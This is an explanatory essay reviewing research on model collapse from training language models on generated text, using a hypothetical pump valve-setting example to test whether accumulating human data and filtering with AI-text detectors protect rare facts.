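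The simplest version of the theory also assumes unlimited memory. Limiting memory adds a third term that depends on the model's size but does not change the floor.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 2.2 million passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model generated the last quarter of each passage, and the researchers used those completions as training data for the next round. The first generated dataset was still useful, but the second was much less so. Mixing in 2% of the original data greatly reduced the damage. The researchers measured only average prediction error in this experiment.

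In another experiment, they tracked separate rare items in arithmetic by training models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare, and models learn new divisors in sudden bursts. Models trained on generated answers failed to learn some divisors that models trained on correct answers learned. This resembles the loss of a rare fact, except that a divisor, unlike a valve setting, follows from a rule.

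### How much harm 1% can do

A later and seemingly more alarming paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), states that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. It proves this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d measured features. In real examples, the answer is the sum given by the correct weights, plus random noise with variance σ². In synthetic examples, the weights are wrong, and c² measures how far the resulting answers are from the right ones on average. For perfect synthetic data, c² is zero.

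When the number of examples n is much larger than d, the error on real data is approximately

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where p is the share of synthetic examples. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not, provided that p and c stay the same, and Dohmatob and colleagues call this floor strong model collapse.

The floor contains p² because the fitted weights are close to an average of the correct and wrong ones, with the wrong ones counting for a share p. The prediction is therefore off by p times the full discrepancy, and squaring that gives p²c². With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001c², or one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. If σ² equals c², the floor is as large as the ordinary error only once there are 10,000 examples per feature. With 10% synthetic data, 100 examples per feature are enough.

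So "collapse" here means that more data stops reducing the error, which may already be very low. Dohmatob and colleagues also write in their introduction that small quantities of synthetic data can make a model produce gibberish, but the formula doesn't support that.

The overall share p is also the wrong number to use for a niche, where generated pages may be the majority. A regression averages conflicting answers, so given 50 statements of 4 bar and 60 of 6 bar, it would predict about 5.1 bar, but a language model is more likely to give one of the two stated values.

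*A Tale of Tails* finds that any fixed share of real data eventually removes the error floor, while *Strong Model Collapse* finds that any fixed share of synthetic data creates one. The results differ because the generated data is flawed in different ways. In the simplest model of *A Tale of Tails*, it omits facts but never states false ones, so a single real example is enough to teach a missing fact. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data is systematically wrong, and real examples have to counteract its errors. Generated pages that never mention the relief valve resemble the first case, and pages that wrongly give 6 bar resemble the second.

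*Strong Model Collapse* also predicts that larger models generally suffer more when the synthetic data is poor, though the effect can reverse once the model passes a certain size relative to the dataset. The researchers tested this by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on synthetic simple stories alone, in versions with 124 to 204 million parameters. Larger versions did better below about 10 billion training tokens, and smaller ones did better above about 30 billion. The experiment measured only average loss, and its "original" stories also came from a language model, Mixtral.

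### Facts that fail while the text stays fluent

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested factual answers directly. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter instruction-following model from Google, and fine-tuned it for about 15 generations on 8,000 short passages from WikiText-2. In three separate series, model-written continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text. (One passage in the appendix calls these the shares of real text, but the results make sense only if they are shares of synthetic text.) Each generation trained for half a pass over the data. The researchers then asked the model 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark: global facts, world religions, and high-school geography, US history and world history.

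They describe three stages. In stage A, the model answers reliably and follows instructions. In stage B, its answers are still well formed and confident, but more of them are wrong. In stage C, accuracy falls to about the level of guessing (28% or less) and the text becomes incoherent. Stage B began late in the series with 25% synthetic text, around the middle with 50%, and early with 100%. With 100%, the model also reached stage C.

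One test question was why the Spanish came to the Americas. In the series with 25% synthetic text, the original model gave the correct answer, to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By the sixth generation, the model gave a wrong answer, to escape oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936.

Individual examples are not very reliable evidence, though. For example, the first generation trained on model output correctly answered a question about Indian religious history that the original model got wrong.

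Training on text close to the subject of the questions slowed the decline in accuracy. Keisha and colleagues repeated the experiment with WikiText passages related to world religions. Accuracy on that subject fell by 0.054 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.837 for general text. At those rates, the loss over 15 generations would be less than one point with the religious texts and nearly 13 with the general ones. Perplexity rose to 35 with the religious texts and to about 170 with the general ones. The comparison appears to use only one series of each kind, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

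The form of the question also affected when accuracy collapsed. For US history with 50% synthetic text, accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but held up until about the eighth when it asked for a short answer. Some of the measured loss may therefore be a failure to handle the prompt or retrieve a stored fact. Some may also come from repeated fine-tuning itself, which can't be separated from the effect of synthetic text because none of the three series used real text alone.

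Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the worry about sparse domains, because it measured facts and found errors that fluent text would hide. But many documents state the facts it tested, and the model had learned them before the experiment began. Most of the training passages were unrelated to the questions. The study therefore shows that a model can lose knowledge it already has. A new model that learns about the pump from the web faces a different problem, because it has no earlier knowledge of the setting to lose.

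### Whether several models decline more slowly

The web contains the output of many models, so experiments that train a single model on its own text may exaggerate the decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models, using OPT-125m and GPT-2. They divided a fixed part of WikiText-2, about 800,000 tokens, equally among the models in each group. After every round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output and divided it equally again.

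A single model did best at first, because it had the most data. Groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. The group of 16 began badly but improved over time. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, a single model declined more sharply, and the best group size over ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text helped single models most, but hardly changed which group size was best.

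Hodel and West suggest that output from a different model contains more new material for the model being trained. Smaller shares of data also mean less training on poor text, which may explain part of the benefit. But in a separate comparison where every model received the same data, OPT paired with GPT-2 did better than two copies of either model, so differences between models seem to matter in themselves.

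Perplexity was again the only measure of performance, and the result could be quite different for a rare fact. If ten documents about the pump were divided among 16 models, at least six models would receive none, and most of the others would probably receive only one. The setting would be preserved only if one of those models learned it from so few documents and then included it in its output. Pooling the output also would not remove an error that most of the models share.

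## Whether keeping human text prevents the decline

Most of the experiments that seem to support premise 5 train each model only on the previous model's output. Developers of real models also train on older web pages, books and papers, which still include the dosing pump's ten authoritative documents. Researchers who keep the human text in the training data usually find that average error levels off or grows slowly, so the most dramatic version of premise 5 is probably wrong. Their results are much weaker evidence about rare facts, because average error can level off even as most pages about the pump come to give the wrong setting.

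### Why old data limits the error

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training each generation of models only on newly generated data ("replace") with training it on that data plus all earlier data ("accumulate").

The theory concerns linear regression. The first model is fitted to a batch of real examples whose answers contain random noise. It then generates answers for a second batch of the same size, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. In the replace set-up, every generation adds as much error as the first, so after n generations the error is n times that of the first model.

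With accumulation, the fresh noise matters less each time.

1. Before generation n, the data consists of n − 1 equal batches. Fitting them together gives the previous model's weights, w<sub>n−1</sub>.
2. That model generates batch n. Fitted alone, the new batch would give w<sub>n−1</sub> + e<sub>n</sub>, where e<sub>n</sub> is the effect of the fresh noise.
3. Fitting everything together averages the two results. The new batch is 1/n of the data, so w<sub>n</sub> = w<sub>n−1</sub> + e<sub>n</sub>/n.

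The error is a squared distance, so generation n adds 1/n² of the first generation's error:

error = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

However many terms the sum has, it stays below π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Generation | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The larger quantity of data is only part of the reason. If each generation trains only on generated data, but on as much data as the accumulate set-up would provide, the error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n.

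Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either that dataset alone or the original stories plus every dataset generated so far. The error on held-out stories rose for every model when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. However, the original stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and children's stories contain few facts that a model could lose.

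A test with pictures of faces is more informative about rare content. The error rose slowly even when generated pictures were added to the original ones instead of replacing them. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include smaller details such as glasses.

### When a model can't train on everything

Developers have limited computing power, so a model may see only part of the accumulated data. In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues compared three ways of using data on two statistical estimation tasks and in fine-tuning language models. Replacing earlier data with newly generated data led to collapse in every task. Models that trained on all the accumulated data remained stable, even as the share of real data approached zero. When each generation trained on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, performance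 worsened slowly.

It isn't clear whether that slow decline ever stops. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the π²/6 result beyond linear regression and includes a simulation of random subsets over 100 generations, in which the error appeared to level off at a higher value than with full accumulation. The simulation estimated a single number, which is far simpler than training a language model.

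For a niche topic, training on a fixed-size subset brings back some of the problems of replacement. Suppose each subset is as large as one generation's batch. In the tenth generation, each original document has a one in ten chance of being selected. The subset includes one of the pump's ten original documents on average, and there is a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) that it includes none, which leaves the model entirely dependent on what earlier models wrote about the pump.

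### What the critics of model collapse concede

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some definitions concern average error on real data, others concern the loss or distortion of parts of the distribution, and one concerns the benefit of additional data. Two of these researchers also worked on both *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Collapse or Thrive*.

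The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions and not under the other. In one experiment with images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped increasing. Neither definition is much help to an engineer who needs the valve setting.

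Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming predictions mostly come from unrealistic set-ups, especially the assumption that developers delete all existing data after training each model. They expect data to keep increasing in amount and quality, and generated text to accumulate alongside human text.

They also calculate how long total collapse, when only one distinct statement remains, would take in the simplest model, where each generation draws D statements at random from the last. The expected number of generations is proportional to D times the entropy of the original statements, a measure of their variety. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

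That is a good reply to the fear that models will end up producing gibberish, but total collapse is the last stage of the process. In the same simplified model, a statement with only one copy still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, however large the corpus is.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the definitions that aren't about average error with the ways data accumulates. The theorems on accumulation therefore leave open whether keeping human text prevents decline under those definitions, which is the question that matters most for a sparse domain.

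### How much new human text is enough

The calculations so far add no human text after the first generation. In June 2026, Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse, even if all the other training data is generated.

The finding comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a preprint of work that later appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. It applies to exponential families, a class of fairly simple probability distributions that includes the bell curve. The outside data point must also be added at every retraining, not just once.

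One real value can matter even among a million generated ones. Suppose each retraining uses M generated values and one real one. The real value pulls the estimate towards the truth by about 1/M of the remaining gap. Random sampling moves the estimate much further, by about 1/√M, but in a random direction. Over M retrainings, the random steps partly cancel and add up to a distance of about √M × 1/√M = 1. The pulls all point the same way and add up to about M × 1/M = 1, so the two effects stay in balance however large M is.

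The balance prevents collapse but doesn't make the model accurate. One of the paper's examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, such as the number of faults a machine has in a year. If the true average is 4 and one real count arrives at each retraining, the formula implies that the model's average keeps varying around 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is only as accurate as averaging two real counts, and adding more generated counts doesn't improve it.

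For a niche, the subject of the outside data point also matters. If it is drawn at random from 10,000 different statements, the valve setting comes up about once in 10,000 retrainings. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from their models. Marsili described the process as "simple and stylised" to ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where he works.

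*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that seems to require much more, namely a high enough ratio of real data. Such a condition may be sufficient for stability without being necessary. Schaeffer and colleagues make that point about an earlier theorem of the same kind.

#### Convergence that takes too long

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, come closer to the way a web corpus grows. They repeatedly fit a bell curve to accumulating data. Each new batch mixes generated and new real values, and the model cannot tell which are which. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum, over all rounds, of

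(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data)

grows without limit. Any fixed real share meets this condition, even 1%. A share that shrinks slowly enough can meet it too.

Convergence can be slow, however. If batches stay the same size and less than half of each is generated, the error shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. At 90% generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much. In the simulated set-up, the error at 99% also rises by 62% before it starts to fall, and a developer who trains a new model every year would never see the benefit.

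The theorem appears to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, where Dohmatob and colleagues found that any fixed share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data can't remove. They assume that the synthetic data is wrong in a fixed way, whereas in Turgeman and Tirer's set-up the model being trained also generates the data, so the data improves as the model's estimates do. A model that fills gaps in its knowledge with the setting of a famous pump is closer to the first case, because that pump will stay famous and the model will tend to repeat the error.

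#### Tests on language models

In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested continual pretraining, in which an existing model is trained further on large amounts of text. Their framework, collapsebench, automates the cycle of selecting data, training and generating text. Accuracy fell consistently over successive rounds when the share of synthetic text was high. Selecting the generated text in realistic ways only partly reduced the damage.

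So average performance can also decline under some conditions. Keisha and colleagues likewise found confident wrong answers even when three quarters of the training text was real, though repeated fine-tuning may explain some of them.

Averages can also hide opposite trends. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on synthetic data could strengthen skills that a model already had and further weaken those it lacked. The study covered instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests, and skills are not the same as facts. But if knowledge behaves the same way, a model would get better at answering questions about popular pumps and worse at answering questions about obscure ones.

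*ForTIFAI* (2025) tests knowledge more directly, with questions about a part of the training data that a model rewrites at every stage. Guessing scores 50%, and the paper counts anything below 75% as failure. A modified training objective delayed failure in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. No original text remains in the rewritten part, so the test resembles a niche whose manuals have disappeared from the web, which is a worse situation than the pump's.

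### What newer crawls have done to models

Developers already train on a web that contains generated text, so comparing models trained on older and newer crawls should reveal any serious harm. The best public comparison is in Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024), which documents an open pretraining corpus. Hugging Face trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 Common Crawl archives, using 27 billion tokens per model.

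Models trained on some archives performed much better than those trained on others, and the latest few archives were among the good ones. The team had no reliable detector for generated text, so to see whether it was the reason, they counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The frequency of these phrases was roughly constant until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. The team concluded that synthetic data did not seem to harm performance drastically and might even improve it, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

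This is good evidence against rapid general decline at the contamination levels of the time. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the generated or AI-edited share of English-only pages has more than tripled since. The test also couldn't have detected the loss of rare facts, because models of this size, trained on so little text, would hardly have learned a fact from ten documents in the first place.

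FineWeb has since added crawls up to June 2025, but nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the newer crawls. Some machine-made junk does get through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched 443 million FineWeb documents for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages, and found one. It didn't measure whether such pages affect a model.

### Ten documents and a doubling number of pages

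The pump example can show which of these guarantees apply to a niche. Suppose the ten human documents stay as they are and nobody writes another. Ten generated pages appear in the first year, 20 more in the second, 40 more in the third, and so on. Each year a new model trains on everything written so far and then writes the next year's pages.

The total amount of data doubles every year, so the newest batch is always half of it. In the regression model, the new noise in each batch therefore adds one half squared, or a quarter, of its variance to the error. That variance halves each year because each batch is twice as large as the last. The total added error is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds 1/2.

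Suppose each year's model also makes a systematic mistake. It reproduces the mix of settings in its training data, except that in one out of five cases where it would have written 4 bar, it writes the famous pump's 6 bar. If c is the share of pages with the correct setting, the new half of the corpus has a correct share of 0.8c, and the overall share falls to 0.9c.

| Year | All pages | Human share | Error from random noise | Pages giving 4 bar |
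|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 1.25 | 90% |
| 3 | 80 | 12.5% | 1.44 | 73% |
| 5 | 320 | 3.1% | 1.48 | 59% |
| 7 | 1,280 | 0.8% | 1.50 | 48% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 35% |

Random error still has a limit when the batches grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula assumes equal batches and gives a limit of 1.645, while the faster growth here lowers it slightly, to 1.5. Turgeman and Tirer prove a more general version for estimates of the average of a bell curve. With no new real data, the expected squared error stays between one and two times its initial value, whatever the batch sizes.

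The guarantee that models converge to the truth no longer holds, because it requires new human text. One new human document a year would not restore it, because that document's share of all pages would roughly halve each year and the sum in Turgeman and Tirer's condition would stay finite. If generated pages instead arrived at a steady ten a year, one new human document a year would be enough in the long run.

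Neither theorem limits the systematic mistake, because both assume that a model's output differs from what it learned only by random noise that averages to zero. In the example, the false setting becomes the most probable answer in the seventh year, and a model that always gives the most probable answer then outputs 6 bar. If ten generated pages were added each year, instead of a number that keeps doubling, this would take about 45 years. How fast generated text grows has a large effect when the errors all go in one direction, but hardly any on random error.

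The 20% rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody corrects a page and that models never look up the manual. A smaller rate delays the change without preventing it. At 5%, the correct share falls by 2.5% a year and takes 28 years to drop below half.

Earlier theory also suggests that bias is harder to control than noise. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which every estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The estimate stays near the truth if the sample size grows faster than the square of the number of generations, but not if it grows only somewhat faster than the number of generations. Generating text cautiously, by favouring more probable outputs, can also introduce bias. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that when a model in a closed loop does this, a single output almost always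 comes to dominate the dataset.

A model could get much worse in niche subjects even if its average performance stayed the same. Suppose a model answers 10% of all questions wrongly and the π²/6 limit applies to this figure. The limit would still allow the error rate to rise to 16.4%, so the model could lose the answers to more than 6% of all questions, including every question about the pump.

Accumulation has one advantage over replacement in the pump case, which is that the ten documents stay in the corpus. A later model could in principle learn the correct setting again, even if many earlier models got it wrong. Whether it does depends on the generated pages that contradict those documents, and on whether the setting still appears often enough in the whole corpus for the model to learn it.

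## Detecting and filtering generated text

Premise 6 is that filters and records of origin do not remove the problem. A developer could in principle use a detector to remove generated pages before training. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on ordinary English prose, but they do much worse on mathematical proofs, small languages and some formal writing. Researchers conducting a survey can correct their total for a detector's known error rates, but a developer filtering training data has to decide whether to keep or delete each page. Wrong deletions could remove much of the good material on a subject with only ten good documents.

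### Two kinds of detector

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Models generate probable words more often than people do, so their output is usually more predictable to another model than human writing is. But predictability also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a chatbot asked to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result is full of unlikely word combinations, so a simple test of predictability misclassifies it as human writing.

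Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a pair of closely related models:

score = surprise at the actual words / surprise at the words the other model predicts.

Both quantities are averages per token. A strange subject raises both, so its effect largely cancels out. Text that scores below about 0.9 counts as generated, and the capybara text scored 0.73.

Binoculars needs no examples of generated text, but it measures whether a model could easily have produced the words. Texts that models have memorised therefore look generated. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. They say that flagging such texts may be undesirable when cleaning a training corpus. Models are unlikely to have memorised a manual for an obscure pump, but they may have memorised the standard safety warnings on its first pages.

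Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and generated text. The company Pangram built one, Open Pangram, by fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 60,000 human, generated and AI-edited texts. In the company's own test on about 2,000 human and 2,000 generated texts, Open Pangram made no errors, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 12.8% of the human texts and missed 10.1% of the generated ones. On another set of 91 human texts, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.5% and Binoculars 56%. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, and Pangram's came from news, creative writing, reviews and educational web pages, which have little in common with data sheets.

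No detector of either kind catches all generated text.

### Judging whole sites

When most text is human-written, even a low false positive rate can make a large share of a detector's flags wrong. If 5% of sites were mostly generated, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the other sites would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such errors by judging whole sites instead of single pages.

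One method takes 15 pages from a site, runs the Binoculars detector on each and summarises the scores by nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier then uses these percentiles to decide whether the site is mostly generated. The classifier was trained and tested on 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before modern language models, and 1,172 copies of such sites in which a model had replaced the main text of every sampled page.

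With one page per site, the system wrongly flagged 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of generated ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. The system did at least as well as these figures in 90% of the trials. One of the few human sites it flagged hosts the Bible, which models have memorised.

He and colleagues then applied the system to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from late 2022, 2.0% were mostly generated. The share rose to 25.0% for sites from the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for those from early 2026. The last figure is based on only 2,839 sites, and the apparent fall may be due more to the detector than to a real change in the web.

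In September 2026, He and colleagues made 67 sites with Wix's newly updated website builder, and their system flagged none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. They therefore treat their figure of 20.9% as a lower bound. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a comparison that included text from the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Commercial detectors also need regular updates. When Pangram released a new version in May 2026, it acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

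The survey also found one advertising account linked to 18 mostly generated sites, each covering a narrow keyword such as eggs. Each site had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, with more than 290,000 in total. A single owner can evidently flood a narrow subject, and if one model writes all the posts, they may well repeat the same errors.

Deleting whole sites can also remove text that people wrote. He and colleagues also examined sites that appeared in Bing's results for how-to questions. Of those they classified as mostly generated, about two-thirds had existed before 2023. In a sample of pages from 883 of these sites, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of the later ones. If an old equipment site switches to generated articles, a filter that drops the site also drops any maintenance guides that people wrote for it in 2015.

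### Why niches are harder

Averaging across a site's pages helps only when the site has enough of them. Suppose a detector classifies 80% of pages correctly, its errors are independent, and a majority vote decides whether a site is generated. It will correctly classify only 80% of sites with one page, but 94% of those with five and 99.6% of those with 15.

DeGenTWeb needs 15 pages from a site that each contain enough English prose and don't mostly repeat the site's other pages. Only 9% of the roughly 1.3 million sites that He and colleagues sampled had that many. In the two least-linked groups of sites surveyed by Visokay and colleagues, the median site has between 9 and 28 pages, depending on the sample, so a small pump manufacturer's site may well have too few. Pooling the 110 pages about the pump across sites would not help, because they have different authors and the average would not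 show which pages to delete.

#### Small languages

Detectors can also fail completely on text unlike their training data. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on human-written Kazakh passages that demonstrably predate ChatGPT and on passages generated by four widely used models. The worst detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages but only 52.2% of the generated ones. Another flagged no passages of either kind. When Ozaman reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged about 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of the generated text.

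In an audit of 52 human passages, only 33 were sound, and some of the others read like machine translations. But the worst detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages.

Training on Kazakh text greatly improved detection. With its threshold set on separate human passages, Ozaman's classifier flagged 0.8% of human text. It caught 98.8% of the text from models represented in its training data, but only 47.1% of the text from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan whose output was not in that data.

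#### Formal and mathematical writing

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that at its default threshold, a classifier marked 76.3% of human-written abstracts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, as generated. A much stricter threshold removed these errors, but the classifier then caught only 1.2% of generated text. They conclude that the classifier responds more to formality than to features specific to machine-generated text.

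This result concerns one classifier and is hard to interpret. Creanga and Dinu also report that it ranked generated arXiv texts above human ones almost perfectly, so some threshold should have separated them well. The dataset they used, M4, may be part of the problem. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that every human arXiv abstract in M4 contains a double space, compared with 2.2% of the generated ones. Four formatting features alone separated the two groups almost perfectly. A detector that learns such cues could classify the same manual differently depending on how a program extracted it from a PDF.

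Better detectors don't necessarily make this mistake. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in its sample. Professional editing, which many manuals receive, may still affect detectors' scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic texts before and after such editing and found practically significant changes in the scores of seven of 13 detectors.

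In mathematical writing, good detectors are more likely to miss generated text than to flag human text. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had 15 models rewrite passages from papers dated 2019 to 2021. Given text extracted from a PDF, Pangram 4 caught 69.4% of the prose by the most advanced models but only 32.4% of their proofs. Binoculars and Open Pangram caught almost none of the proofs when limited to flagging one human passage in 1,000. One likely reason is that formulas leave a writer little choice of wording, which is even more true of a table of valve settings.

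Huang and colleagues then trained detectors on more than 30,000 pairs of human and generated proofs. The detectors caught 87.7% of the advanced models' proofs when given the extracted text and 91.8% when given an image of the page, at the same false positive rate. So detection is possible in a specialised field with thousands of examples to train on.

A niche with ten authoritative documents has too few to calibrate a detector, or even to check an existing one well. Ozaman set thresholds with 391 human passages and estimated that a nominal false positive rate of 1% could be from 0.4% to 2.6%. If a detector flags none of the pump's ten documents, its false positive rate on such documents could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate it would have a 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5%, chance of flagging none of them.

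### What a filter does to the pump's pages

In the pump example, ten authoritative documents and 40 generated pages give the correct setting of 4 bar, while 60 generated pages give 6 bar. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the generated pages and wrongly removes 30% of the authoritative documents. If it removes correct and incorrect generated pages at the same rate, seven authoritative documents, eight correct generated pages and 12 incorrect ones remain. Generated pages still make up 74% of the total, but 15 sources now give the correct setting and 12 give the wrong one.

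If the same filter removes 70% of the authoritative documents, three remain, and the false setting leads 12 to 11. The table adds two filters with error rates from the studies above.

| Generated pages removed | Authoritative documents removed | Authoritative left | Generated left | Statements of 4 bar | Statements of 6 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 80% | 30% | 7 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
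| 80% | 70% | 3 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| 32.4% | None | 10 | 68 | 37 | 41 |
| 98.5% | 76.3% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The fourth row uses Pangram 4's detection rate on proofs and assumes no false positives, so every authoritative document remains, but the false setting still leads narrowly. The last row uses Creanga and Dinu's figures for their classifier. It deletes three-quarters of the authoritative documents but almost all of the generated pages, so the true setting leads by more than three to one.

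The ratio of the two survival rates decides which setting leads. Let k<sub>A</sub> be the share of authoritative documents that the filter keeps and k<sub>G</sub> the share of generated pages. The false value leads after filtering when

k<sub>G</sub>(2w − 1)G > k<sub>A</sub>A,

where A, G and w have the same meanings as before. With ten authoritative documents, 100 generated pages and w at 0.6, this becomes 20k<sub>G</sub> > 10k<sub>A</sub>. The filter therefore has to keep authoritative documents at more than twice the rate of generated pages for the truth to lead. A filter that removes authoritative documents at a higher rate than generated pages, as the worst detector in the Kazakh study would, is worse than no filter at all.

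Even a successful filter makes statements of the correct setting rarer. They fall from 50 to 15 in the second row and to three in the last. A model learns a fact only if it appears often enough in the whole corpus, so the filter could keep the model from learning the correct 4 bar as well as the incorrect 6 bar. The model might then abstain, or it might give the famous pump's 6 bar anyway.

### Quality filters and duplicates

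Most filters in use are designed to detect poor text, not generated text. They use fixed rules or a quality classifier, which is a model trained to score how closely a page resembles examples of good writing. These filters remove a lot of machine-made junk, but a fluent generated article about a pump can easily pass.

He et al. describe the filtering rules of Dolma, an open training corpus. The rules delete lines that don't end in punctuation, then reject texts with heavy repetition, few alphabetic words, too few common English words or too many bullet points. Many of these features are normal in technical documents. For example, a data sheet might give a valve's setting as "Relief valve: 4 bar", with no full stop. The first rule would delete that line but keep a sentence in a generated article that wrongly says "The relief valve opens at 6 bar."

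Dolma's rules rejected about one in five sufficiently long English pages from the 2014 archive. Those pages predate modern language models, so people must have written nearly all of them. He and colleagues wanted only continuous prose, so these losses were acceptable to them, and they did not record how many of the rejected pages were technical. A classifier trained to prefer encyclopedia articles or educational pages could have a similar bias and might score a generated tutorial above a scanned parts list.

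Removing duplicates can also discard rare facts. Suppose a manufacturer sells ten versions of a pump, each with a manual that is identical to the others except for one table of settings. Software that removes near-copies may keep one manual and delete the other nine, along with the only authoritative record of the settings for those nine versions.

### Resampling instead of deleting

A developer doesn't have to treat a detector's score as a verdict. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used the scores to decide how often each text should appear in the training data. If q is the detector's estimated probability that a text is generated, the chance of selecting that text is proportional to

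(1 − q)<sup>b</sup>.

The exponent b corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as generated. Their formula gives b a value of about 7.5, so the chance of selection falls steeply as q rises. A text with q = 0.2 is about 35 times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.5. They drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, with repeats, but used no text more than ten times.

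They tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, which they fine-tuned repeatedly on mixtures of Wikipedia text and model output. The training procedure had no labels showing which texts people had written. In one GPT-2 series, training on all the text raised perplexity from 29.3 to 31.8 over nine generations, while resampling held it at 29.7. Across all settings, final perplexity was 1.5% to 25.7% lower with resampling.

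When the pool contained equal amounts of human and generated text, training on the resampled set even worked better than training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen generated text is useful. But the resampled set was about three times as large as the human-only set, counting repeats, which may explain part of the gain.

These experiments were easier than the pump case. Human text made up at least a third of every mixture, compared with 9% of the pages about the pump. The detector was trained on ten kinds of text, including scientific writing. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 86% when its training data included neither the kind of text being tested nor the model that generated it. Drayson and colleagues measured average performance and text quality, so the results don't show whether any rare fact survived.

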